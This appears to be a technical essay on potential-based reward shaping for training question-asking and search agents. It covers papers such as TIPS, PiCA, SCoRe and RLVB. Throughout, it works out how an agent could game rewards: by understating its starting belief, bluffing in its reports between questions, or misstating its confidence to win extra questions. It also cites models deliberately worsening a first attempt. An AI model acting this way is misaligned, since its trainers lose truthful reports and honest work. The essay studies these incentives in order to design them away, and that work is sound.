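If exact shaping doesn't change the best policy, its benefit has to come from the learning process. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed how shaping affects Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. He compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial Q-values are each higher by Φ(s).

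Given the same experiences, the two learners change their estimates by the same amounts. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's update. The second learner's update compares its discounted estimate for the next state, which contains an extra γΦ(s′), with its estimate for the current state, which contains an extra Φ(s), so the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added. Since Φ(s) raises the Q-values of all actions in a state equally, the learners also choose actions alike under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods that learn estimates from other estimates.

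A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state, which would leave the learner nothing to work out about the future. A bad potential can't change the best policy, but it can slow convergence and waste exploration, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Low guesses can be especially harmful, and Wiewiora cites earlier work in which learners whose initial values were too low sometimes took exponential time to first reach a goal. The log score is never positive, so it amounts to a pessimistic guess.

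Exact shaping does even less when trainers use complete returns instead of Q-values, as they often do for language models. With the closing term and γ = 1, the shaping rewards from question t onwards add up to −S_(t−1). This sum depends only on what the agent knew before the question, so it can't be used to judge whether that question was better than another. It can still reduce noise in training, because it corrects for how promising the conversation already was.

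Per-question rewards can distinguish good questions from bad ones when a method credits each question with r_t alone or uses a learned estimate for everything after the next few steps. Crediting r_t alone loses the guarantee, as the switch example showed, and a learned estimate keeps it only as far as the estimate is accurate. So if a method uses complete returns, a large gain from supposedly exact shaping needs another explanation.

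### TIPS

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, train language models to answer questions with a search engine and present their reward as potential-based shaping. Before the first search and after each later turn, a "teacher" model reads the conversation S and computes

Φ(S) = log Σ p(A | S), where A runs over the acceptable answers.

This is a log score that accepts any correct wording. If both "sofa" and "couch" are on the list, moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the score. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model in training and is replaced from time to time. The reward for each turn is α(Φ(S_k) − Φ(S_(k−1))), where α is a weight, and the final answer receives the outcome reward.

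Xie and colleagues argue for invariance with a telescoping sum. With γ = 1 and the last potential set to zero, the shaping rewards from turn k onwards add up to −αΦ(S_(k−1)), which doesn't depend on anything the model writes from turn k on. Their proof says that a last potential of zero "can always be enforced by subtracting a constant from Φ", but no single constant does this, because Φ(S_K) differs from one finished conversation to the next. Their pseudocode computes a potential for the initial prompt and for each later stage, then takes the plain differences, without a final reward of −αΦ(S_K). As written, the method adds αΦ(S_K) to the objective. One would have to check the training code to see whether the experiments included that final reward.

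The same paper describes a variant in which the mistake is more obvious. It rewards a turn only if the turn raises the potential above its previous maximum in the conversation. The rewards add up to the final maximum minus the maximum so far. This sum can affect which policy is better, because the final maximum depends on what the model searches for. Xie and colleagues argue that it can't, because it depends only on those two numbers.

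The results are still good. Xie and colleagues trained on two question sets and tested on seven, allowing at most four searches per question. They compared TIPS with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict returns) and with GRPO, which compares rollouts within a group and needs no critic. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to an acceptable one.

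| Average exact match | GRPO | PPO | TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.54 | 37.28 | 41.71 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.86 | 30.15 | 33.60 |

For the larger model, the gain over PPO is 4.4 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as 11.8% relative to PPO's score of 37.28. Most of the gain comes from questions that require several facts. Exact match rose from 32.94 to 42.96 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 63.71 to 64.31 on TriviaQA. Scoring the conversations added about 12% to the computation.

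I doubt that exact shaping produced these gains. Xie and colleagues trained with complete returns, so if the closing term had been in place, TIPS would have differed from PPO only in what the critic had to predict. That difference might have been enough to produce the gains, since PPO's accuracy stagnated or drifted late in training and a steadier critic could have prevented this. But I think a simpler explanation is more likely, which is that the added final score produced some of the gains. It rewards a model for finding good evidence even when its final answer is wrong, which an outcome reward never does.

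The tests with different weights fit either account. When Xie and colleagues kept the average shaping reward between 0.05 and 0.3, all three models improved on PPO by a relative 7% to 12%. Between 0.3 and 1, one model gained 3.1%, one gained nothing and one lost 3.4%. They suggest that large shaping rewards compete with the outcome reward. A shaping reward that exactly preserves the optimal policy doesn't compete with the outcome reward at any weight, although large values can still make the critic's predictions noisier.

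The change of task is probably small in their setting. The model can search up to four times without penalty, so gathering better evidence rarely conflicts with answering correctly. Average response lengths also don't suggest that the models generally search too much. Compared with PPO, responses were about twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and less than half as long for the smaller one. If each search carried a penalty, as in the stopping example, the missing closing term could matter much more.

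### PiCA

*PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different potential for the same kind of search agent. It trains a separate model to estimate f(t), the probability that the conversation will end in a correct answer, and sets Φ = log f(t). With γ = 1, each step earns log(f(t)/f(t−1)).

At the end, f(T) should be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. After a correct answer the potential is log 1 = 0, so the closing term is zero and leaving it out changes nothing. After a wrong answer the potential would be log 0, or minus infinity, and no finite closing term could cancel it. In practice the estimate never reaches 0, so the model receives a large but finite penalty.

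Liu and colleagues add the last step's reward to the outcome reward, so correctness counts twice. This is nearly harmless if correctness is the trainer's only goal, because both rewards favour the same answers. But it changes the task if each search carries a penalty, because doubling the reward for a correct answer makes more searches worth the penalty.

PiCA penalizes each search step from the third onward, and the penalty can grow with the number of steps. Liu and colleagues added it because summing the step rewards alone might invite reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). The penalty is not a potential difference and deliberately changes the task. When a model was trained with the outcome reward and the penalty but without the log-success rewards, it kept shortening its responses, and its performance collapsed after about 100 training steps. With all three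 parts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an average exact match of 42.6, against 41.7 for TIPS, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 39.6, against 33.6. These comparisons measure the entire recipe, including a reward model trained on about 60,000 annotated conversations, so they don't show that log f(t) is the better potential.

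## Fixing the starting belief so that it cannot be understated

If the trainer asks the agent to state its belief before the first question, the agent controls its own starting score, S_0. The total reward is S_T − S_0, so the agent can raise it by stating a worse belief at the start, even if it asks the same questions, gets the same replies and ends with the same belief. Telescoping doesn't prevent this, because it cancels only the scores between the first and the last.

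### How much a false start earns

Suppose the agent believes p before any question but states q, and that this doesn't change its later questions or beliefs. Then only the score that the trainer subtracts is different. By the agent's own probabilities, the expected total rises by

Σ p(i) S(p, i) − Σ p(i) S(q, i).

This is the expected score the agent loses by reporting q when it believes p. Under a strictly proper score, the loss is positive for every q other than p, which makes honesty the best choice for the final report but the worst for the opening statement. If the agent's beliefs are calibrated, its average measured gain over many episodes rises by the same amount.

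In the game with four equally likely animals, an honest agent gains 2 bits by finding the answer. Now let the agent state 0.97 for the cat and 0.01 for each of the others. A quarter of the time the cat is the answer, the opening statement scores −0.04, and the measured gain is only 0.04. The rest of the time the statement scores log₂ 0.01 = −6.64, and the gain is 6.64. The average is

¼ × 0.04 + ¾ × 6.64 ≈ 4.99 bits.

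The extra 2.99 bits are the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform belief to the stated one. The agent can gain them without knowing the answer by picking any animal and claiming to be nearly sure of it, because that claim will be wrong three times out of four.

| Opening statement | Expected gain, log score (bits) | Expected gain, quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ for each animal (honest) | 2 | 0.75 |
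| 0.97, and 0.01 for each of the others | 4.99 | 1.44 |
| 0.997, and 0.001 for each of the others | 7.48 | 1.49 |
| 1, and 0 for each of the others | infinite | 1.5 |

Under the log score, every tenfold cut in the small probabilities adds about 2.5 bits to the inflation, without limit. The quadratic score caps the inflation at 0.75 here. With n equally likely answers, the cap is 1 − 1/n, which is also the honest gain from finding the answer. A false starting belief can therefore at most double the measured gain, but the agent can still earn as much by misstating that belief once as by asking all its questions.

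A starting belief is understated when it scores lower than the agent's real belief, and a confident mistake inflates the measured gain the most. Suppose the agent believes "dog" with probability 0.7 and gives each of the other three answers 0.1. If it pretends to know nothing and states ¼ for each, it adds 0.64 bits to its expected gain. If it states 0.97 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the others, it adds 4.63 bits. But the pretence of ignorance is probably harder to catch, because many trainers would expect a uniform opening statement.

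Small misreports lower the expected score only slightly under a proper scoring rule, so a small misstatement of the starting belief raises the reward only slightly. A model that starts out honest therefore has only a weak incentive at first. The incentive grows as the stated belief moves away from the actual one, and nothing in the reward counteracts it.

Prediction markets that pay each trader the change in score avoid the problem because the market maker sets the opening estimate. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, define this estimate as a default set by the mechanism. Chen and Vaughan's argument for honest reporting relies on the trader having no control over the earlier estimate.

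### The opening statement is an action

The shaping theorem rules out a reward for understating the starting belief only if the agent hasn't acted before the trainer starts counting. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes shaping as adding only a constant to the sum of the rewards. But if the trainer starts after the opening statement, the leftover term is −S(p_0, y), which depends on what the agent wrote.

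Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the same kind of error in a published shaping method. The method learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each state-action pair from an expert's advice. Its inventors had argued that the best policy stays the same if every potential starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s, a), where Φ is the current potential, so actions with a low potential look better than they are. They tested this on a grid of four squares with an expert who rewarded steps away from the goal. The agent never learned the shortest route, even with more exploration, until they added Φ(s, a) back to each action's value when the agent chose an action.

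*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a general rule: if a potential depends on the action, its effect has to be removed from the learned values. Methods that train a language model directly on its returns have no table of action values to correct, so the trainer has to correct the reward instead. Here that means adding the starting score S(p_0, y) back to S_T − S_0, which leaves S_T as the reward.

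There is a way to do this that keeps the reward for each question. Give the state before any statement a potential c, which the trainer fixes in advance. With γ = 1, the opening statement then earns S(p_0, y) − c, and the whole episode earns

(S_0 − c) + (S_T − S_0) = S_T − c.

Whatever the agent gains on its questions by stating a bad p_0, it has already lost on the statement. With c = −2 in the animal game, and the dog as the answer:

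| Opening statement | Reward for the statement | Reward for the questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ for each animal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.97 for the dog | 1.96 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.97 for the cat | −4.64 | 6.64 | 2 |

The constant c can differ from one secret to the next, as long as nothing the agent writes affects it. If the return discounts later rewards and the statement counts as a step, the reward for the statement should be γS_0 − c.

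How much the repair encourages honesty depends on how training assigns credit. If the method credits the statement of p_0 with only its own reward, an honest p_0 maximizes the expected reward, because S(p_0, y) − c is still a proper score. If the method also credits the statement with all later rewards, the total is S_T − c whatever the agent states. A false p_0 then no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either, so p_0 may still be useless as a record of what the agent believed.

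Adding the closing term without fixing the starting belief makes the problem worse. The closing term subtracts S_T, so the shaping rewards add up to −S(p_0, y), and the agent can raise this sum only by stating a worse starting belief.

### Models that learn to correct their own work

The best available evidence that training can produce this behaviour comes from a related problem, in which a model writes an answer and then revises it. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write a short program and then a second version, without telling them whether the first one worked. Let r_1 and r_2 be the fractions of tests that the two versions pass. When the reward was only the improvement, r_2 − r_1, training often raised it by lowering r_1. Cho and colleagues call this deliberate, but they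 infer that from learning curves, which can't show intent. The first program is also an attempt at the task, not a statement of belief. Stating a false belief should be easier to learn, because it doesn't damage anything the model needs later, while a bad first program gives the revision a worse start.

Their remedy was to add back part of the first score:

R = (r_2 − r_1) + w r_1 = r_2 − (1 − w) r_1.

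Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with the chosen value, w = 0.5, produced a model that passed all the tests in 45.0% of problems at the first attempt and 54.2% at the second. Holding the first attempt fixed and training only the revision gave 46.4% and 48.6%.

A weight of one half leaves half of the incentive in place, since lowering r_1 still raises R if r_2 stays the same. It was probably enough here because spoiling the first program would usually have spoiled the second, lowering r_2 too. Before this training, the model hardly revised anything. In 93% of the cases where its second program was wrong, that program was nearly identical to the first. A stated starting belief isn't tied to the final one in this way, so the trainer should add back the full S_0.

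*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) uses the same half weight for a different reason. Its agents read one another's answers and revise their own, and an agent that was right from the start would earn nothing if only improvement were rewarded. So the reward in each round is the average of the improvement and the new score, which equals s_t − ½s_(t−1), where s_t is the score after round t. The opening answer's score still counts against the agent at half weight.

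Rewarding improvement doesn't always make the first attempt worse. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which scores each of two attempts 1 or 0 and adds a bonus of α(r_2 − r_1) to the second attempt's reward. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) retrained SCoRe as a baseline with α = 10, which makes the two rewards add up to 11r_2 − 9r_1. The total is 2 for two right answers and 11 for a wrong answer followed by a right one. If training credited the first attempt with this total, the model could get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong and then correcting itself.

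The original experiments showed no clear sign of that. On a set of mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% before training to 60.0%, with or without the bonus. On a set of programming problems, it fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%. SCoRe has an earlier training stage that penalizes first attempts for differing from the original model's, which may have helped, although the stage's stated purpose is to stop the second attempt from becoming a copy of the first.

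### What each remedy costs

The trainer can replace the agent's opening statement with a prior of fixed probabilities, such as ¼ for each animal. This is easy when there is a list of possible answers. An open-ended game may have no such list, and the log score also requires the prior to give the true answer a probability above zero.

With a fixed prior, the questions also get credit for what the agent already knew. An agent that starts with 0.7 on the dog, correctly, is 1.49 bits ahead of a uniform prior before it asks anything, and the first question is credited with those bits even if it is worthless. This doesn't favor one policy over another if the method counts complete returns, but it makes the average gain a poor measure of how useful the questions were. A simulator that can work out the correct belief from the replies so far removes the need to guess a prior, but few realistic tasks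 come with one. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) has agents write down their beliefs but bases the main reward on the exact belief, which the simulator can verify.

Auzina and colleagues measure the starting belief before the agent writes anything. They take the probability of the secret word after the task prompt alone, so nothing in the episode can lower it. This adds little computation, but the trainer needs access to the model's token probabilities, and a readout from such a short text may be noisy. The measurement also has to come before any written reasoning that precedes the first question, because that text could change the readout. Auzina and colleagues switched this kind of reasoning off to save space.

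The model's weights still affect the readout, so the starting belief can drift during training even though no single episode can change it. *CIGPO* (2026) removes this influence by taking every readout from a frozen reference model, which sees the question and the evidence gathered so far. The readouts then measure how much the evidence helps the frozen model, which may differ from how much it helps the model being trained.

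If the trainer rewards only the final score, S_T, there is no starting belief to understate. However, the questions no longer receive separate rewards. In the work of Cho and colleagues, setting w = 1 reduced the reward to r_2 alone, and the two programs became so similar that the model didn't learn to correct itself. The final score also varies with the difficulty of the secret, which adds noise when the trainer compares conversations about different secrets.

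**A reward for the opening statement.** Adding a reward of S(p_0, y) − c for the opening statement keeps the reward for each question and works with stated beliefs. Of these remedies, only this one gives the agent a reason to state its starting belief honestly, provided the method credits the statement separately. But some of the reward then depends on how much the agent knew before the conversation, which no question can change. The trainer must also use the same score and weight for the statement as for the questions, because at half weight, half of the inflation comes back.

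### Group baselines

Many training methods for language models compare rollouts with others from the same prompt. They subtract the group's average return from the return of each rollout, so only the differences matter. If every rollout in the group has the same S_0, then

(S_T − S_0) − average(S_T − S_0) = S_T − average(S_T).

Every rollout in the group has the same starting score, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. Even a badly wrong readout of the prompt therefore can't change which rollouts training reinforces. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't reintroduce the starting score, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the spread of the rewards.

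Auzina and colleagues compare rewards turn by turn in groups of 16 rollouts. The shared S_0 appears only in the rewards for the first question, where subtracting the average removes it. (They also replace negative improvements with zero, and after that step the cancellation is no longer exact.)

If the baseline pools rewards from all the turns, understating S_0 still inflates the first question's credit. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), IGPO, which rewards differences between consecutive turns, pools the rewards from every turn of every rollout in a group. If the trainer subtracts the average of such a pool and each rollout has five rewards, lowering the shared S_0 by 5 bits raises each first-question reward by 5 bits and the average by 1. After subtraction, the first question's reward is 4 bits higher and each of the other four is 1 bit lower, so the rollout's total is unchanged.

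None of this protects a starting belief that the agent states. Each rollout then contains its own sampled statement and its own S_0. Suppose four rollouts all end with certainty about the dog, but one opened with 0.97 for the cat:

| Opening statement | S_0 (bits) | Return | Return minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ for each animal (three rollouts) | −2 | 2 | −1.16 |
| 0.97 for the cat (one rollout) | −6.64 | 6.64 | +3.48 |

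Training makes the last rollout's text more likely, including its false statement, and the three honest rollouts less likely, although all four agents learned the same thing. Cho and colleagues used this type of baseline, subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. Each rollout had its own first program, and the baseline didn't stop r_1 from falling when improvement was the only reward.

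The same failure can occur with a token-based readout if the trainer takes it after the rollout has sampled a plan or a sentence of reasoning, because the rollouts in a group then no longer share the same readout. The trainer can restore the cancellation by reading the belief from the bare prompt and using that number for the whole group.

### A new "before" belief for every question

In a worse design, the trainer asks for a belief before each question and another after each reply, and pays the difference. This looks like a careful way to measure the effect of one question. But if the agent states b_t before question t and a_t after the reply, the total is

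Σ (S(a_t, y) − S(b_t, y)).

The sum of the rewards telescopes only if the belief stated before each question, b_t, has the same score as the belief stated after the previous one, a_(t−1). If the agent can state a new belief between questions, it can understate what it knows at every question, and the expected inflation is the sum of the expected score losses from misreporting.

Take eight equally likely animals and three questions that each halve the number remaining. An honest agent earns 1 bit per question. A dishonest one is honest after each reply, but before each question it gives 0.01 to all the remaining animals except one, and the rest to that one:

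| Question | Animals remaining | False "before" belief | Honest gain (bits) | Expected measured gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 → 4 | 0.93, and 0.01 seven times | 1 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 4 → 2 | 0.97, and 0.01 three times | 1 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 2 → 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Total | | | 3 | 11.15 |

If the trainer had used each "after" belief as the next "before" belief, the false opening statement would have inflated the reward once, for a total of 5.83 bits. Fixing the opening statement as well would have brought the total back to 3 bits.

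An agent can earn reward even from useless questions. With four animals left, it can ask "Is it alive?", learn nothing, and still earn 2.99 bits on average by reporting a false belief beforehand and its true belief afterwards. That is more than it would earn from a question that halved the possibilities if it reported its beliefs honestly. Twenty such useless questions earn about 60 bits and bring the agent no closer to the answer. The trainer has given the same state two potentials, one on arrival and a lower one on departure, so the agent collects the difference every time it passes through, just as the bicycle earned its bonus by riding back and forth.

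The fix is to reuse a_(t−1) as b_t, which also halves the number of readouts. CIGPO does this by construction, because its reward is the reference model's log-probability of the answer given the evidence up to turn t, minus its log-probability given the evidence before turn t. The evidence before one turn is the evidence up to the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed. *TreeHCA* (2026), which trains agents that use tools over several turns, scores the conversation before and after each turn with the same fixed instruction. The conversation after one turn is also the starting point for the next, and the agent never states a belief that it could understate.

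A trainer may have a good reason not to reuse one turn's "after" readout as the next turn's "before" readout. A turn usually contains the agent's reasoning as well as its reply, and taking the "before" readout after the reasoning would isolate the effect of the reply. But if the agent then reasons its way towards a wrong answer just before asking, that readout falls, and the reply is rewarded for recovering the lost score. Such reasoning would look like an ordinary mistake in the transcript. The trainer can safely keep the separate measurement by also including the change in score across the reasoning in the reward, since the fall before the question then cancels the extra gain after it.

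## Misreporting between questions: when it cancels out and when it pays

With the starting belief fixed, the agent can still misreport its beliefs in the middle of the conversation. If a false report after question t changes S_t by d, then r_t changes by d, r_(t+1) changes by −d, and the total reward stays the same.

Take the animal game again, with the dog as the answer and the log score. Here is what happens if only the report between the two halving questions is false:

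| Report after the first reply | First reward (bits) | Second reward (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ dog, ½ cat (honest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ⅛ dog, ⅞ cat | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| ⅞ dog, ⅛ cat | 1.81 | 0.19 | 2 |

The one exception is a report that gives the true answer probability zero, because its log score is minus infinity and can't be cancelled. The trainer can avoid this by raising very small probabilities to a fixed minimum before scoring them.

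With an undiscounted sum, the agent therefore has no reason to misreport between questions, but no strict reason to be honest either, because only the last report has a lasting effect on the total.

The training method can break the tie. If it credits each report with r_t alone, honesty is strictly best, because S_(t−1) is already fixed when the agent writes p_t. Reporting ⅛ and ⅞ then lowers the reward by 0.60 bits on average. If the method also counts the later rewards, the credit is S_T − S_(t−1), which doesn't include S_t, so the tie remains.

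Training can favour false reports if rewards are credited to the wrong words. Suppose a language model states p_t and asks question t+1 in the same message. If the trainer credits the whole message with r_(t+1) = S_(t+1) − S_t, the model gets a higher reward for stating a p_t that scores worse. The matching loss falls on the previous message, which contained nothing false. The rewards still add up to S_T − S_0, but training makes understated beliefs more frequent. To prevent this, the trainer should credit the words that state p_t with r_t and the words of the question with r_(t+1).

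### What discounting does

With discounted plain differences, each intermediate score S_t has a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(t−1). This is positive if γ is below 1, so a strictly proper score now makes honesty strictly best at every step. But the incentive is weak. With γ = 0.9, the first report has a weight of 0.1, so the false report that would lose 0.60 bits if scored by itself loses 0.06 bits. With γ = 0.99, it loses 0.006 bits.

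With the matching rewards γS_t − S_(t−1), the intermediate scores cancel and the return is γ^T S_T − S_0. The agent is therefore again indifferent to what it reports between questions. The closing term also removes S_T, so the final report doesn't matter either.

| Rewards | Weight on an intermediate score | Weight on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differences, γ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain differences, discounted | (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) | γ^(T−1) |
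| Exact shaping, no closing term | 0 | γ^T |
| Exact shaping with closing term | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows because exact shaping is designed not to change which behaviour is best, and stating a belief is a behaviour. If the outcome reward depends only on the agent's final answer, adding exact shaping gives the agent no incentive to state its beliefs honestly at any point.

Ending conversations at random has the same effect as discounting. Suppose γ = 1 and each conversation has a 10% chance of ending after every report, whatever the agent writes. Only the last report counts, and this is the first report with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.09, the same weights as with γ = 0.9. The drawback is that a tenth of the conversations end after one question.

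### Indifference leaves the choice to other incentives

If the reward doesn't depend on an intermediate report, any small benefit from another source determines what the agent writes. With a penalty for long messages, for example, the agent does best by reporting whichever belief takes the fewest words. False reports can also be useful if a helpful user corrects them. If the agent falsely says that the animal is almost certainly an owl, the user may reply that it is a mammal, which gives the agent information without using up a question.

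Honesty also has a benefit that doesn't come from how reports are scored. A language model reads its own earlier messages, so a false belief in the transcript may mislead it later and lower S_T. The benefit depends on how much the model relies on those messages.

The benefit can be larger when the trainer, or the software running the conversation, acts on the reports. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the questioning stops once the agent gives either one a probability of at least 0.9. The agent believes one of them with probability 0.92. Another reply, which would be right 90% of the time, would raise its score by 0.17 bits on average. If the agent reports 0.92, the conversation ends with that as its final score. If it reports 0.89, it gets another question, and the false report cancels out of the total, so it gains the 0.17 bits without a penalty. Understating its confidence also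 helps the agent if the software grants extra searches to agents that sound unsure.

Exaggerating confidence to stop is less attractive, because the exaggerated report becomes the final one and its score counts. An agent that believes 0.8 and reports 0.9 loses 0.06 bits on average. It will still exaggerate if the penalty per question is large enough. From a belief of 0.8, the same reply is worth 0.36 bits, so with a penalty of 0.5 bits per question, asking loses at least 0.14 bits, which is more than the agent loses by exaggerating.

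The simplest remedy is to let the agent decide openly whether to continue, with whatever penalty the trainer sets for continuing. The agent then has no need to misstate its belief to influence that decision. A trainer who wants to keep the threshold can apply it to a measure of the agent's belief that the agent doesn't write itself.

### Scoring forecasts that influence decisions

A related problem arises when someone pays an expert for forecasts and then acts on them. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, consider a decision maker who asks what would happen under each of several actions, takes one, and sees only its result. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no score can make honesty strictly best for all the forecasts, because forecasts about the other actions are never tested. Othman and Sandholm had already proved this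 for two outcomes.

Chen and Kash show that random choice can solve the problem. Suppose a trainer has two candidate questions and asks an expert for the chance that the user can answer each one. The true chances are P_1 = 0.6 and P_2 = 0.2, and the expert reports q_1 and q_2. The trainer then picks question i with probability q_i/(q_1 + q_2) and pays

- 2(q_1 + q_2) − (q_1² + q_2²) if the user can answer
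- −(q_1² + q_2²) if not

The user can answer with probability (q_1P_1 + q_2P_2)/(q_1 + q_2). The expected payment is therefore

2(q_1P_1 + q_2P_2) − (q_1² + q_2²) = P_1² + P_2² − (P_1 − q_1)² − (P_2 − q_2)².

The expected payment is highest when both reports are honest. An honest expert expects 0.40, while one who reports 0.2 for both questions expects 0.24. The payment works because it makes up for how rarely the trainer tests each forecast. Chen and Kash's general rule does this by dividing part of the payment by the probability of the chosen action. The drawback is that, even with honest forecasts, the trainer asks the worse question a quarter of the time.

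Their result assumes that the expert cares about the decision only because it affects this payment. A question-asking agent also earns S_T − S_0, so it has a separate reason to care which question comes next. Adding a Chen–Kash payment would not by itself make such an agent honest.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Rewarding the prediction with a proper score gives the expert a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. In a version of their example, the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to a bad outcome. Under the quadratic score, an honest prediction earns 0.25 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the expert recommends the second. An assistant would have the same incentive if it asked what a user wants, recommended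 a draft and earned a score for predicting the user's rating.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the acceptable payments are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's success. For example, let u be the value of the outcome to the decision maker and m the expert's forecast of its average. The payment mu − ½m² sells the expert m shares for a total price of ½m². If the true average is μ, the expert's best forecast is m = μ, which earns it ½μ² on average. The expert therefore earns an average of 0.32 if the decision maker takes an action worth 0.8 on average, and 0.125 if the action is worth 0.5, so it recommends the better one.

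This limits what the decision maker can learn. The expert has a strict incentive to be honest only about the recommendation, the expected value of the recommended action, and a forecast of any evidence the decision maker will observe privately. That leaves out the variance and the chance of a particular outcome. For a question-asking assistant that also makes recommendations, it's probably safer to reward the success of the recommendation and keep score improvements for facts that the recommendation can't change.

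### Paying the full score of every belief

A trainer who wants honest reports throughout can reward each reply with S_t itself instead of the change in S_t. No later reward subtracts S_t, so every report counts in full and honesty is strictly best each time.

But adding these rewards over the episode changes the task. Log scores are never positive, so every report before certainty lowers the total. In the animal game, the two halving questions lead to scores of −1 and 0, for a total of −1, while an agent that asks nothing gets 0. The quadratic score has the opposite problem, because an agent that knows the answer gets another 1 for every pointless question.

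Neither happens if the method compares several reports written at the same point in the same conversation and credits each with only its own reward. Subtracting the group average then removes the shared S_(t−1), just as it removes a shared S_0, so rewarding S_t is equivalent to rewarding S_t − S_(t−1). The choice between them matters only when the method adds rewards across turns.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* uses comparisons of this kind. Its method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), trains vision-language models on puzzles in which they gather evidence and then commit to an answer. Before each action, the model lists the answers it still considers possible. The simulator computes the exact probabilities from the evidence. The main reward compares the model's action with what a good player would do given those probabilities, and does not depend on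 the list.

An optional second reward scores the list. It treats the listed answers as equally likely and takes the expected log score under the exact probabilities, with further terms for lists that are too long and for the action the list would justify. In one puzzle, an object is under one of four cups, and the model has lifted two without finding it. Listing the two remaining cups scores −0.07 and listing all four scores −2.64. Listing only one of the remaining cups scores −9.92, whether or not the object is under it.

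The experiments compare training with and without this second reward. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, with the same amount of training data:

| | Main reward only | With the list scored as well |
|---|---|---|
| Lists exactly right, training games | 39% | 57% |
| Lists exactly right, new visual puzzles | 60% | 82% |
| Correct answers, training games | 35.3% | 35.9% |
| Correct answers, new visual puzzles | 23.9% | 21.7% |
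| Correct answers, household robot tasks | 55.5% | 45.8% |

Here "training games" means new instances of the games used in training. Scoring the lists made them more accurate but didn't improve the answers, possibly because the model came to rely on any list that named a single answer. It committed to that answer 95% of the time, even when the evidence still allowed several. The lists did not improve in every model. In tests with Qwen3.5-4B, 53% of them were exactly right with the second reward and 60% without it.

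The runs without the second reward also show what can happen to stated beliefs when no reward depends on them. Before training, the three models listed several answers but committed to one anyway in 3% to 68% of the turns where committing was premature. After training on the main reward, they did so in 0.1% to 2.2%. The share of lists that were exactly right changed by between −5.8 and +12.5 percentage points on the training games and fell by 5 to 8 points on the new puzzles. So the stated beliefs didn't become useless here, even though no reward depended on them, and the models acted on them more consistently. But training lasted only 20 to 35 updates and nothing in these puzzles rewarded a false list, so this is weak evidence about longer training or about agents that can gain by misreporting.

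### Several traders and one running belief

The cancellation also depends on one agent receiving both rewards that contain S_t. In Hanson's market scoring rule, a design for prediction markets, they usually go to different people. The operator publishes an opening estimate p_0. Any trader can replace the current estimate p_(k−1) with a new one, p_k, and once the truth is known receives

S(p_k, y) − S(p_(k−1), y).

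In effect, each trader receives the score of the new estimate and pays the score of the old one. These payments telescope, so the operator pays S_T − S_0 in total. With the log score and a uniform opening estimate over N answers, the operator can lose at most log N, as Chen and Vaughan show for the general case. For four animals, that limit is 2 bits.

A trader who reports only once can't affect the old estimate, so a proper score makes an honest report its best choice.

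A trader who reports twice may do better by bluffing. Suppose trader A replaces p_0 with p_1, trader B replaces p_1 with p_2, and A then replaces p_2 with p_3. A's total is

S(p_1, y) − S(p_0, y) + S(p_3, y) − S(p_2, y).

The score of p_2 is subtracted from A's reward, but B chose p_2 after seeing p_1. If a false p_1 makes p_2 bad enough, A gains more by correcting B than it lost on the false report. A lone agent can't do this because it corrects its own estimate. Without B, p_2 is the same as p_1, so their scores cancel.

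Ghoneim and Williamson give an example about whether a company will release some software in March or June. Trader A believes March has a probability of 0.4. Trader B starts at 0.7 and adds 0.1 to whichever month the current estimate favours. The opening estimate is 0.5, and the payoffs use natural logarithms:

| Step | Estimate for March | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A bluffs | 0.50 → 0.51 | −0.0042 |
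| B follows | 0.51 → 0.80 | |
| A corrects | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.3819 |
| A's total | | 0.3777 |

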